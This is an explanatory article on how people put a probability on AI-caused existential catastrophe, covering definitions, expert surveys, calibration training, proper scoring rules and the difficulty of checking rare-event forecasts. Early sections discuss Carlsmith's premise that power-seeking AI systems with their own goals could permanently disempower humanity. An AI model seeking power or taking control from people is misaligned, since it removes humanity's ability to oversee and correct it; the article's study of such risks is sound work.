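# Putting a Number on Existential Catastrophe: Calibration Training, Urn Comparisons and Repeated Self-Surveys

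## What does a probability of existential catastrophe mean?

An existential catastrophe is an event that kills all of humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential for a good future. People who worry about artificial intelligence often ask one another for their p(doom), an informal name for a person's credence, or degree of belief, that AI will cause such a catastrophe. Public answers range from below 0.01%, given by the computer scientist Yann LeCun in 2024, to above 95%, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Most people reach their number by intuition. Psychologists and forecasters refine such intuitions by methods such as practicing on questions with known answers, comparing the event with a draw from an urn, and asking oneself the same question many times. These methods all require a definite question, and p(doom) isn't one as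 people use it, because they differ on what counts as doom and by what date.

### Catastrophe, extinction and disempowerment

The usual definition comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, who in *The Precipice* (2020) called an existential catastrophe "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction is the clearest case, but Ord also counts outcomes in which humanity survives and loses nearly all of that potential, such as a permanent worldwide tyranny or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. He includes in "humanity" any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to, so the end of the biological species need not be an existential catastrophe if worthy successors carry on.

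Human disempowerment means that people permanently lose control over their own future, for instance to AI systems with goals of their own. Whether that amounts to an existential catastrophe depends on what the systems do with the control. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) treats the two separately. The fifth of its six premises is that AI systems permanently disempower roughly all of humanity, and the sixth is that this would be an existential catastrophe. A reader who expects uncontrolled AI systems to build a good future anyway could accept the fifth premise and reject the sixth. Carlsmith is less hopeful, and thinks it a mistake to expect intelligent systems to converge on good goals just because those goals are right.

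Ord's definition depends on the word "potential", which he deliberately leaves without a precise meaning. One option he mentions is to measure potential by the best future still open to humanity. A catastrophe has then happened if the best remaining future is worth only a small fraction of the best one available before. Carlsmith points out in a footnote that "open" can be read too broadly. Suppose a totalitarian regime takes over the world permanently. Its rulers almost certainly won't step down and let a splendid civilisation flourish, but they could, just as anyone standing beside a window could jump out. If that is enough to make such a future "open", the takeover has destroyed no potential, which is surely wrong.

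We could instead define an existential catastrophe as a drastic fall in the expected value of the future, which is the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probability. This definition has two problems. First, expected value depends on what people know, so bad news can lower it. If astronomers found the universe to be much smaller than they had thought, the expected value of the future might fall steeply, and the discovery would count as an existential catastrophe although nothing had happened to anybody. Second, the definition makes the catastrophe itself depend on somebody's probabilities. A credence in it becomes a credence about a credence, and one has to specify whose credence and after how much reflection. Carlsmith leaves the puzzle open and uses a looser definition, an event that drastically reduces the value of the paths civilisation could realistically take.

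How much this matters depends on which outcomes account for most of a person's probability. Someone who thinks that AI, if it goes wrong, will kill everyone and leave nothing of value behind can ignore the footnote, since that outcome destroys potential on any reading. But if someone mostly fears a gradual loss of control, their estimate could change a lot depending on the reading they choose.

### Credence in something that happens once

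A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. It is not a frequency, so a person can have a credence about a unique event. Many people find this odd because the familiar examples of probability are repeatable. A fair die shows a six in about one throw out of six, but there is no series of human histories in which to count AI catastrophes. Still, a juror can be 90% sure that the defendant was in the house on a certain night, although that night came only once and the defendant either was there or was not. The 90% describes how strongly the juror believes this, given the evidence they have heard.

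This doesn't make every number as good as every other. Credences have to fit together. A person's credences in a claim and in its denial must add up to 1, and a narrow event can never be more probable than a broader one that contains it. For two claims A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A),

where P(B | A) is the credence in B on the supposition that A is true. These rules tie a person's answers to one another. They do not choose the answers: one person can obey them all and be at 1%, and another can obey them all and be at 60%.

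People also don't always have a single number to report. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural networks, said in 2024 that his own impression of the risk was above 50%, but that he lowered it to 10–20% after taking other people's opinions into account. Carlsmith called the report's estimate of about 5% by 2070 "highly-unstable", and a year later raised it to more than 10%. Carlsmith gave a number because, Carlsmith argued, a phrase like "significant risk" communicates less and makes disagreement harder to locate. AI Impacts, in its *FAQ* on its surveys of AI researchers (2025), adds that policy decisions rest on guesses about the future whether or not anyone states them, but concedes there is little reason to think such forecasts are highly reliable.

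### One speaker, six answers

Suppose a friend asks Ruth how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, and she says 12%. The friend then varies the question, while Ruth's opinions stay the same throughout the conversation.

| What the friend asks about | Ruth's answer | Where the difference comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 | 12% | (starting point) |
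| The same, at any time | 18% | 6 points for catastrophes after 2070 |
| Existential catastrophe from any cause by 2070 | 15% | 3 points for pandemics, nuclear war and the rest |
| From AI by 2070, if someone builds advanced AI by then | 15% | She puts 80% on someone building it, and thinks AI harmless on this scale otherwise: 0.12 ÷ 0.80 = 0.15 |
| From AI by 2070, if present policy continues | 16% | She expects strict controls to bring the risk down to 6% |
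| Human extinction from AI by 2070 | 3% | Most of the catastrophes she imagines leave people alive |

Ruth's answers differ by a factor of six, although she has not changed her mind about anything. The two answers of 15% match only by coincidence. The policy row is the easiest to overlook. Ruth thinks it 60% likely that present policy continues and 40% likely that governments impose strict controls, and her opening figure is the weighted average of the two cases (0.6 × 16% + 0.4 × 6% = 12%). Her 12% therefore already allows for controls that nobody has yet imposed, and quoting it as the risk under present policy understates her estimate of 16%.

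In 2023 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano estimated a roughly 20% chance of an AI takeover, and a close to 50% chance that humanity would irreversibly ruin its future, by one means or another, within ten years of building powerful AI. A newspaper headline reported the second estimate as a 50% chance that AI ends in "doom".

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to estimate the chance of a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. Their answers, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), varied with the date, the cause and the pace of AI progress. If progress is slow, and AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, the median estimate for an AI-related catastrophe was 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, and AI by 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical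 tasks, the medians were 1%, 5% and 10%. For a catastrophe of that size from any cause by 2100, again with rapid progress, the median was 15%.

None of these is a probability of existential catastrophe. Humanity could lose a tenth of its members and recover, or permanently lose control of its future with far fewer deaths, so p(doom) could be higher or lower than the experts' figures. Other pollsters use a much lower death toll to define "catastrophe". The Institute for Security and Technology, in *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), set it at 10 million deaths, roughly one person in eight hundred.

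Small changes in a question's wording can have puzzling effects. In 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI venues and gave each of them one of three questions at random (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025). The first asked for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The second added a limit of a hundred years. The third asked about the same outcome arising from human inability to control advanced AI. The third describes a narrower event than the first, since AI advances could also end in disaster in other ways, yet its median answer was 10%, against 5% for the other two. No individual was inconsistent, since each saw only one version. The gap is also smaller than it looks. Of those who saw the loss-of-control version, 51% answered 10% or more, against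 47% for the general one, and because people favour round numbers, this small difference was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

Some pollsters build an assumption about policy into the question. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, reused the general version of the question for the audience of a talk at Harvard and told respondents to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". Before the talk, the median answer of the 89 people they could match across both surveys was between 40% and 60%. That is about ten times the researchers' 5%, but the added assumption cannot explain the whole difference. These people had chosen to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they ticked ranges whereas the researchers had typed numbers, and they answered more than two years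 later, after AI had advanced further. Kestin and Soares list all of these differences.

### What people in the field answer

In May 2021 a researcher at MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, at organisations including OpenAI, DeepMind and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and 44 replied. The researcher asked how likely the future was to be drastically less valuable than it could have been, first because humanity had done too little technical research on AI safety, and second because AI systems had not done what the people deploying them wanted or intended. The median answer was 20% for the first cause and 30% for the second, with means of about 30% and 40%.

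Some respondents gave two answers that were much further apart. One answered 20% and 90%, reasoning that technical research was necessary but that much else also had to go right. Another answered 10% and 50%, but noted that the 50% included futures in which nobody ever builds AI good enough to reach the best outcomes, and that on a narrower reading it would be about 15%. This person's estimate therefore changed by a factor of about three depending on how they read the question. At about the same time, a different team asked 75 researchers at a partly overlapping set of organisations about the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI. The median estimate was 10% for a catastrophe at any time and 5% for one within fifty years.

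The respondents gave these figures before the release of ChatGPT, so they are out of date as a measure of what the field believes. More recent answers come from the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting of people who lead work on existential risk and AI safety. In February 2026 its organisers asked attendees: "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Fifty-nine people agreed to have their answers published. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Nine people answered 70% or higher.

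The question sets a date, but it does not mention AI, and it asks about disempowerment whether or not the result is a catastrophe. Respondents interpreted it differently. One put extinction below 10% and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Another did not count any future in which considered human preferences still had a major influence, even if no present-day humans were around. A third was thinking mostly of nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Some of the spread from 5% to 95% must therefore come from people answering different questions, though probably not all of it. The group is also a selected one, as its organisers acknowledge, because people who work on existential risk have usually already decided that the risk is large. One critic objected that the guests came mainly from one cluster of opinion in the field. The median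 of 25% is a summary of these 59 people's views, and the much larger sample of AI researchers that Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 gave 5% to a similar question with no date.

More careful wording would remove some of the disagreement, but it would not show which of the remaining numbers to trust. We can check a weather forecaster's probabilities by collecting the three hundred days on which she gave a 10% chance of rain and seeing whether it rained on about thirty of them. Forecasters call this match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies calibration. There is no similar set of cases for existential catastrophe, so nobody can build a record of hits and misses on it. If the event is extinction, nobody will be left to check the forecasts. If people are still running their own affairs in 2070, they will have a single "no", which is consistent with a forecast of 5% and only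 weak evidence against one of 60%. Anyone who checks will find that same "no" however large the danger was, unless they are living under the systems that displaced people.

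## How does calibration training work, and what does it achieve?

In calibration training, people answer large numbers of questions that have known answers and use their record of hits and misses to learn how often they are right when they feel 70% or 90% sure. The training takes only a few hours, but most people have never done it, as Yudkowsky has remarked. Trainees usually become less overconfident. The evidence that they also get better at telling what they know from what they don't is much weaker.

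### A training session

Suppose Ruth, who put an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 12%, takes a test of 100 statements such as "The Danube is longer than the Rhine". She marks each one true or false and writes down how confident she is in her answer, from 50% (a guess) to 100% (certainty). If her confidence were below 50%, she would pick the other answer. The trainer then sorts her answers by stated confidence and counts how many in each group were right.

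| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| 70% | 20 | 13 | 65% |
| 80% | 15 | 10 | 67% |
| 90% | 15 | 11 | 73% |
| 100% | 10 | 8 | 80% |

Plotting the last column against the first gives Ruth's calibration curve. A perfectly calibrated person's points lie on the diagonal, so that 70% of the answers they give with 70% confidence are right. Ruth's curve is too flat, because her guesses do slightly better than chance and she is wrong one time in five when she is certain. Her confidence averages 71.5%, but she got 65% of the answers right, so she is overconfident by 6.5 percentage points.

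*Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of the early experiments, constructs the curve in the same way and includes the words "over the long run" in its definition of calibration. Luck matters a great deal in a short test. A perfectly calibrated person who gives 15 answers at 90% will get 11 or fewer right about one time in eighteen, so Ruth's 73% could be bad luck. Trainers therefore use many questions and look at the whole curve.

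Ruth then sees her calibration curve and learns that she was right only about 73% of the time when she said she was 90% sure. She takes another test with new questions, and the trainer scores her again. This time she can say 75% where she used to say 90%, or save 90% for answers she has better reasons for.

Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, describe a three-to-four-hour commercial calibration course. Participants take six tests totalling 200 questions, half true-or-false statements and half questions about quantities. After each test they see the correct answers and how their score compares with the one they should have expected. The course also teaches ways to challenge an answer before settling on it. In a "premortem", participants assume that their answer is wrong, think of a plausible reason why, and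 adjust their confidence or range. They also learn to compare a bet on their answer with a spin of a wheel whose odds are known, a technique closely related to the urn comparison.

For questions about quantities, trainees give a range. If the question is the length of the Danube, the trainee writes down a low and a high value and aims to be 90% sure that the true length lies between them. A calibrated person's ranges contain the true value about 18 times out of 20. Someone whose ranges contain it only 11 times has to make them wider. The course tells participants to start with an extremely wide range and narrow it, because people who start from a best guess tend to stay too close to it. Lichtenstein and colleagues trace this explanation to the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who called the best guess an "anchor".

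A trainee can easily cheat by giving 18 ranges that run from zero to a trillion and two that are certainly wrong. They would score exactly 90% without knowing anything about the subject.

### Calibration and knowledge

The same trick works with probabilities. Suppose Ruth and Ben forecast the same ten events for the coming month, and four happen. Ben knows that about 40% of such events happen, so he says 40% every time. Ruth researches each question and says 90% for five and 10% for the other five.

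To compare them we can use the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 50% to everything scores 0.25.

| Questions | Outcome | Ruth says | Squared error, each | Ben says | Squared error, each |
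|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | happened | 90% | 0.01 | 40% | 0.36 |
| 1 | did not happen | 90% | 0.81 | 40% | 0.16 |
| 5 | did not happen | 10% | 0.01 | 40% | 0.16 |
| **Mean of all 10** | | | **0.09** | | **0.24** |

Ben is perfectly calibrated, since 40% of the events he put at 40% happened. But nobody could use his forecasts to decide which of the ten events to prepare for. Ruth is slightly miscalibrated. Of the five events she put at 90%, four (80%) happened, and of the five she put at 10%, none did. Her score is still far better than Ben's because she can tell likely events from unlikely ones, an ability forecasters call resolution or discrimination.

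The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score splits exactly into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − resolution

Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen, so it is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for both friends. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between what a person said and how often it came true. It is 0 for Ben and 0.01 for Ruth. Resolution measures how far the frequency in each group of a person's forecasts is from the overall frequency. Ben has only one group, so his resolution is 0. Ruth's groups came true 80% and 0% of the time, against 40% overall, so her resolution is 0.16. Her score is therefore 0.24 + 0.01 − 0.16 = 0.09.

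If we ranked the two on calibration alone, Ben would win. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), a paper on testing AI forecasters, similarly warns that calibration can penalise useful forecasting. The split also shows the limits of calibration training. Perfect calibration would have improved Ruth's score only from 0.09 to 0.08. The rest of her score depends on what she knows about the ten events, which a training session on rivers and capital cities doesn't teach her.

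### Why honesty gives the best score

A scoring rule is proper if people get the best score they can expect by reporting what they really believe. The Brier score is proper. Suppose Ruth's credence in an event is p and she reports r. Her penalty is (1 − r)² if the event happens and r² if it doesn't, so the penalty she expects is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

She can't change the first term on the right. The second is smallest when r = p, that is, when she reports the probability she believes. If she believes the probability is 70%, she expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 70%, 0.25 for reporting 90% and 0.30 for reporting 100%.

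Many natural-looking rules lack this property. Suppose the trainer used the difference between probability and outcome as the penalty, without squaring it. Ruth would then expect a penalty of 0.42 for honestly saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%. She would do best to claim certainty about everything she thought more likely than not, and her trainer couldn't tell how confident she really was.

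Like the Brier score, the logarithmic rule is proper. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalizes extreme errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. If a forecaster gives 0% to something that then happens, the logarithmic penalty is infinite, while the Brier penalty is 1.

The argument also assumes that people care only about their average score. If a hundred forecasters compete for a single prize, some of them can improve their chances of winning by exaggerating, because bold forecasts are more likely to finish first as well as last. Scoring rules also can't be applied until someone finds out what happened.

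### Overconfidence, and how much feedback helps

Alpert and Raiffa, two decision theorists at Harvard, carried out the best-known experiments on ranges. Their *A progress report on the training of probability assessors* circulated as a draft from 1969 and was published in 1982. They asked students who already knew the basics of decision analysis for ranges that would contain the true value with 98% probability. The true value fell outside these ranges 46% of the time instead of 2%. Other students gave 99.8% ranges, which should have missed 0.2% of the time but missed 40% of the time, so the students hardly distinguished between a 2% chance and a 0.2% chance. A third group gave values they would find "astonishingly" low and high, and the true value fell outside these 38% of the time.

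Alpert and Raiffa then tried training. Three further groups gave ranges for ten quantities, received a detailed report on their results, were urged to spread their extreme values, and then gave ranges for ten new quantities. In two of the groups combined, the share of true values falling outside the 98% ranges fell from 39% to 23%. In the third, it fell from 21% to 9%. This is a real improvement for one round of feedback, but even the best group missed more than four times as often as it should have.

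Other researchers gave people more practice or more information, with uneven results. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe a German experiment in which 22 students cut their misses from 39% to 12% over four sessions with extensive feedback. In another experiment, 31 people forecast quantities such as a future consumer price index with years of past figures in front of them. Their 98% ranges missed the true value 42% of the time. On 11 of the 14 questions, they would have had no misses if they had used the lowest and highest past values as their range. A cinema expert predicted attendance at two theatres for more than a year and saw the true figure every time, but improved only in the first few days.

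Weather forecasters are the best calibrated. In two experiments, they gave ranges for the next day's high temperature that should have missed 25% of the time and actually missed 27% and 21% of the time. They are probably so good because they make such forecasts daily and find out the next day whether they were right, though nobody had tested this explanation. In a separate study, however, forecasters looking up to five days ahead were badly calibrated.

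*Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) reports the most intensive training trial. In the first experiment, people completed 11 sessions of 200 items each and received full feedback every time. They learned a lot, almost all of it after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions showed the same pattern. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others, so practising on trivia may not make people better calibrated on questions about AI.

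Three months to a year later, the two psychologists retested some of these trainees and compared them with untrained people and eight experts, as reported in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980). The experts had all studied probability judgment and included Lichtenstein and Fischhoff themselves. Everyone answered the same 500 questions, such as which of two cities had more people.

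| | Untrained (12) | Trained (15) | Experts (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers right | 68% | 67% | 75% |
| Typical gap between confidence and accuracy | 11 points | 7 points | 10 points |
| How often they claimed 100% certainty | 22% | 10% | 8% |
| Share right when they claimed certainty | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Sensitivity to difficulty (ideal = 1) | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The trained group was clearly the best calibrated, months after its last session, and its members had stopped claiming certainty about things they got wrong. The eight experts knew that people tend to be overconfident, but they overcorrected and were all underconfident.

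The last row qualifies the trained group's success. It gives the rise in people's confidence from hard questions to easy ones, divided by the rise in their accuracy. If accuracy rose by 20 points and confidence by only 6, the ratio would be 0.30. By this measure the trained people were no better than the untrained. They had lowered their confidence on easy and hard questions alike, which suited a test on which they got about two-thirds of the answers right, as they had in the last round of training. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff concede that the group may have been lucky in the difficulty of the test.

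Kelly and Mandel found something similar four decades later. They tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after the commercial course, with questions about the populations of cities. The analysts' 90% ranges were much too narrow before the course, and the course improved the ranges a lot. But on true-or-false questions, the analysts were underconfident before the course and even more underconfident after it. Analysts who improved a lot on one task were no more likely than the others to improve on the other task (the correlation was −0.06). The study had no untrained comparison group, but repetition alone seems unlikely to have helped on one task and hurt on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made people less confident in general and did not improve their ability to judge how much they knew.

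Being less confident means moving towards 50%. If people applied this lesson to p(doom), they would lower an answer of 95% and raise an answer of 1%, whether or not either answer had been wrong.

### An hour of training in a forecasting tournament

Forecasting news events is closer to forecasting AI than answering trivia questions is. Between 2011 and 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence community ran four yearly tournaments in which university teams forecast political and economic events. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited volunteers and randomly assigned some to a training module that took less than an hour. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared the trained and untrained forecasters in each year.

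They scored everyone with Brier's original formula, which adds the squared errors for "yes" and for "no" and so runs from 0 to 2, twice the scale used for Ruth and Ben. In the first year the untrained forecasters averaged 0.42 and the trained ones 0.38, which is about 10% better. The trained groups did 12%, 6% and 7% better in the next three years. The paper's abstract gives the range as 6 to 11%, which leaves out the second year's 12%. Each group had between 97 and 205 members, and the difference was statistically significant every year.

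On yes-or-no questions, a drop from 0.42 to 0.38 is roughly the difference between a calibrated forecaster who is always 70% sure and one who is always 75% sure. That seems a good result for an hour's work, and the random assignment makes this the strongest evidence that training improves forecasts.

It is less clear how much of the gain came from better calibration. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covered the first two years and found that training improved both calibration and resolution. The volunteers had little overconfidence for training to reduce. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) estimated their overconfidence at about 3 percentage points over three years, and at 1 point for forecasters who had both received training and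 worked in teams.

The module was also very different from Ruth's 100 statements. It covered common biases and the meaning of calibration, and taught people to start from the frequency of similar events, average independent estimates, use statistical models and revise their forecasts as news came in. In the first year, some volunteers took a different module that taught them to question assumptions and imagine best and worst cases. They improved by 11%, as much as those who took the first module. Perhaps both modules taught something useful, or perhaps any lesson that makes people take more care would have helped. The untrained group received no substitute lesson, so Chang and colleagues cannot tell these explanations apart.

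Two further results from the tournament suggest why trained forecasters did better. In the fourth year, they ticked boxes to show which principles they had used, and their forecasts were more accurate when they had compared the event with similar ones. They did so in fewer than one explanation in ten, and better forecasters may simply use this method more. Trained people also revised their forecasts more often, especially in the third year, when they made 4.3 forecasts per question against 1.9 for the untrained. This appears to explain part of their advantage in the first and third years. Forecasting for a season in an earlier tournament and seeing the outcomes, without training, did not make people significantly more accurate.

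All these gains come from questions that resolved quickly or, in general-knowledge tests, already had answers. The tournament questions asked, for example, whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date, and each season lasted about nine months. Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, in *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, found modest gains from under half an hour of training among 153 business students, who made 52 forecasts of American college football over 11 weeks. Most of the training also involved middling probabilities. True-or-false tests only allow confidence ratings between 50% and 100%, so nobody can express a chance of one in a thousand. The main exception is the outer edges of Alpert and Raiffa's ranges, where people did worst.

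### Thirty questions about AI

In November 2024 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini invited readers of his website to answer thirty forecasting questions about the state of AI in 2027 and 2030 (*You should forecast the future of AI*). The questions covered the value of the leading companies, unemployment, mathematical theorems proved by AI and the damage AI might cause. Carlini asked readers for 90% ranges and gave them no training beforehand.

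The ranges showed overconfidence before anyone knew the answers. For one question, readers estimated what share of the human participants the best AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest. Many gave narrow ranges that lay so far apart that, as Carlini (2025) observed, at most half of the readers could be right whatever happened. If readers were well calibrated, about nine in ten of their ranges would contain the truth over many such questions. Anyone unsure could have answered "between 0% and 100%". Carlini saw the same overconfidence throughout the survey, both among people who expected AI to transform everything and among those who expected it to fizzle out.

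The respondents were readers of one researcher's website and had nothing to gain from accuracy, so the survey may overstate how overconfident people are when more depends on the answer. The ranges were wider on the question closest to catastrophe. Nearly all of those who thought AI might cause a million deaths or a trillion dollars of damage also allowed for the possibility of no damage.

In February 2025 Carlini thought it was too early to grade the answers, though one question was close to settled because OpenAI's model o3 ranked in the top 1% of human programmers on the contest site CodeForces. Some readers had given ranges that ended below 50%, which Carlini thought was probably wrong even at the time. Forecasters in a survey about AI progress in 2025 instead guessed too high. They expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill, to reach about 90%, but it ended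 the year nearer 80%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*.

Grading all thirty answers together will need care, because the questions are connected. A reader who is 70% sure that AI progress will be fast might make thirty predictions at 70% that will all come true if it is and all fail if it isn't. This reader will be right either thirty times or never, and will look badly calibrated either way, even if 70% was a sensible credence. In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) proved a general result behind this example. People who learn each outcome before making the next forecast should always expect to be calibrated, but without that feedback they should expect it only if they regard the events as independent. Kadane and Lichtenstein concluded that efforts to train people to be calibrated "may be misplaced". Their objection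 applies to grading any one person's forecasts about AI, since most of these depend on how fast the technology advances. It does not apply to the readers' ranges for the programming contest, because at least half of those must miss however fast AI advances.

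## Does the skill carry over to a rare event that cannot be scored?

Calibration training could help with forecasts of an AI catastrophe if overconfidence is a general habit. Ruth learned from her test that she is right about 73% of the time when she feels 90% sure. If she is overconfident in the same way on every subject, she can correct for it on questions about AI too. She may not need more feedback, since the trainees in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's longest experiment learned almost all they did from their first set of results. The short training that Chang and colleagues tested also improved forecasts of political events, which are very different from trivia.

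Unlike those political events, an AI catastrophe may be decades away, may be very improbable, and may leave nobody able to score the forecast. When the writer Nassim Taleb and others attacked the Good Judgment Project as a false guide to extreme risks, Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who worked on the project, replied with Lu and Mellers (2022) that assessing such risks "never was the goal". The project was meant to help intelligence analysts, so it needed questions that resolved quickly. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) went further in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, calling forecasting tournaments "misaligned" with the goal of producing useful forecasts of existential risk. They proposed to supplement ordinary scores by testing how well forecasters predict one another's judgments, but allowed that the gains might extend only one to five years ahead.

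### Correcting an error nobody has measured

Ruth's test showed her how far to correct her 90% answers. She has never given a 1% answer and found out what happened, so she doesn't know whether her feeling of "1%" is too high or too low. If she applied the general lesson, to be less sure of herself, she would raise the 1%.

Raising the estimate may be a mistake. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* cites several studies in which people overestimated rare events. Part of the reason may be arithmetic. If an event's true probability is 0.1%, an error can raise a person's estimate by many percentage points but lower it by at most a tenth of a point, so even random errors raise the average. Someone too confident in dismissing a real danger would be right to raise their estimate, but only outcomes could show which mistake a person is making.

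### How many forecasts does it take to check 1%?

Suppose Ruth assigns a 1% probability to each of 300 events, and none of them happens. If the events are independent and each has a true probability p, the chance that none happens is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. With 3,000 events it is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰.

| True rate | Chance that none of 300 happens | Chance that none of 3,000 happens |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% | almost 0 |
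| 1% | 4.9% | almost 0 |
| 0.1% | 74% | 5.0% |
| 0.01% | 97% | 74% |

A true rate above 1% would produce a clean record of 300 forecasts less than one time in twenty. By the usual convention, Ruth can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than 0.99%. But she can't tell how far below 1% it is. A rate of 0.1% or one in a million fits her record even better, so her 1% could still be too high by a factor of ten or ten thousand.

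To put the upper bound at another rate p, she needs n events such that (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or roughly n = 3/p. Checking a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 events, and checking a rate of one in a million takes about three million.

Her record would not be much more informative if a few of the events did happen. If the true rate is 1%, she should expect three of the 300 events to happen, but she would see six or more about one time in twelve. Six is also the number she should expect if the true rate is 2%.

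Carlini's survey about the future of AI had thirty questions. If Ruth answered thirty questions a year and gave 1% every time, she would need ten years to collect 300 answers and a century to collect 3,000. The events would also have to be similar enough to an AI catastrophe for the result to carry over, and independent of one another, which the events in AI forecasts mostly aren't.

The Brier score barely distinguishes between very small probabilities. When an event doesn't happen, the penalty is 0.0001 for a forecast of 1% and 0.000001 for a forecast of 0.1%. Training in the Good Judgment Project improved scores by about 0.02 on the same scale, roughly 200 times the difference between those two penalties. A forecaster can therefore have an excellent record while confusing 1% with 0.1%, a tenfold error that matters for decisions about human extinction.

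### Forecasts 25 years ahead

Few people have systematically checked long-range forecasts. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, looked into old forecasts and found many too vague to score. Even a precise forecast can become impossible to check, for instance if the agency that published the relevant figures stops doing so.

The best evidence comes from Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. Thirteen forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for changes to national borders. All the outcomes were known by 2022.

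Specialists forecast nuclear weapons more accurately than non-specialists, with average Brier scores of 0.034 and 0.057. When specialists gave a country a probability above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, against 45% for non-specialists. Expertise made no difference on borders (0.097 against 0.092). Both groups became less accurate as the horizon lengthened, and errors grew two and a half times faster for borders than for nuclear weapons. So forecasters have some long-range skill in at least one field, although the samples were tiny and the forecasters spent only about a minute on each country.

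However, Tetlock and colleagues wanted to give forecasters a fair chance, so they looked for kinds of change that happen in 5% to 25% of cases over 25 years and deliberately excluded anything rarer. The answer scale also went up in steps of ten percentage points, so forecasters had to round estimates below 5% down to zero. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero. Nobody can tell from these data whether a zero meant 4% or one in a million.

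The 1997 group did answer one question about an unprecedented kind of disaster, a nuclear war. (The question counted any use of a nuclear weapon in combat, which has not happened since 1945.)

| Nuclear weapon used in combat within | Proliferation specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

No such war had broken out by 2022, so the specialists scored better, but this is very weak evidence for their view. On average, the specialists gave 25 years without nuclear war a probability of 89%, and the others gave it 82%, so the peaceful outcome favours the specialists by a factor of only 1.09. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a war had begun before 2007, the specialists' average Brier score would have been 0.85 and the others' 0.73, so a single event would have reversed the ranking. The two groups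 also nearly agree about the next 50 and 100 years, so knowing which has done better so far doesn't help estimate the longer-term risk.

People also have trouble adding up risk over time. If an event has the same probability f in every period, and the periods are independent, its probability over T periods is

1 − (1 − f)ᵀ.

A 1% chance each year compounds to a 63.4% chance over a century. Forecasters who gave 10% or more for the first five years mostly gave lower figures for 10 and 25 years than this compounding implies. They may have stayed too close to their first answer, or they may have expected the danger to decline. Anyone who gives similar probabilities for an AI catastrophe by 2030 and by 2100 could check which explanation applies to them.

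### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It was the largest attempt so far to have skilled forecasters estimate the chance of human extinction. The 169 participants included 80 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record on short-range political and economic questions. The other 89 were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats or existential risk in general.

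Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explained the design in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then revised them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next the organisers merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. Finally, each team read other teams' forecasts and could revise its own once more. Participants also wrote more than five million words explaining their reasons.

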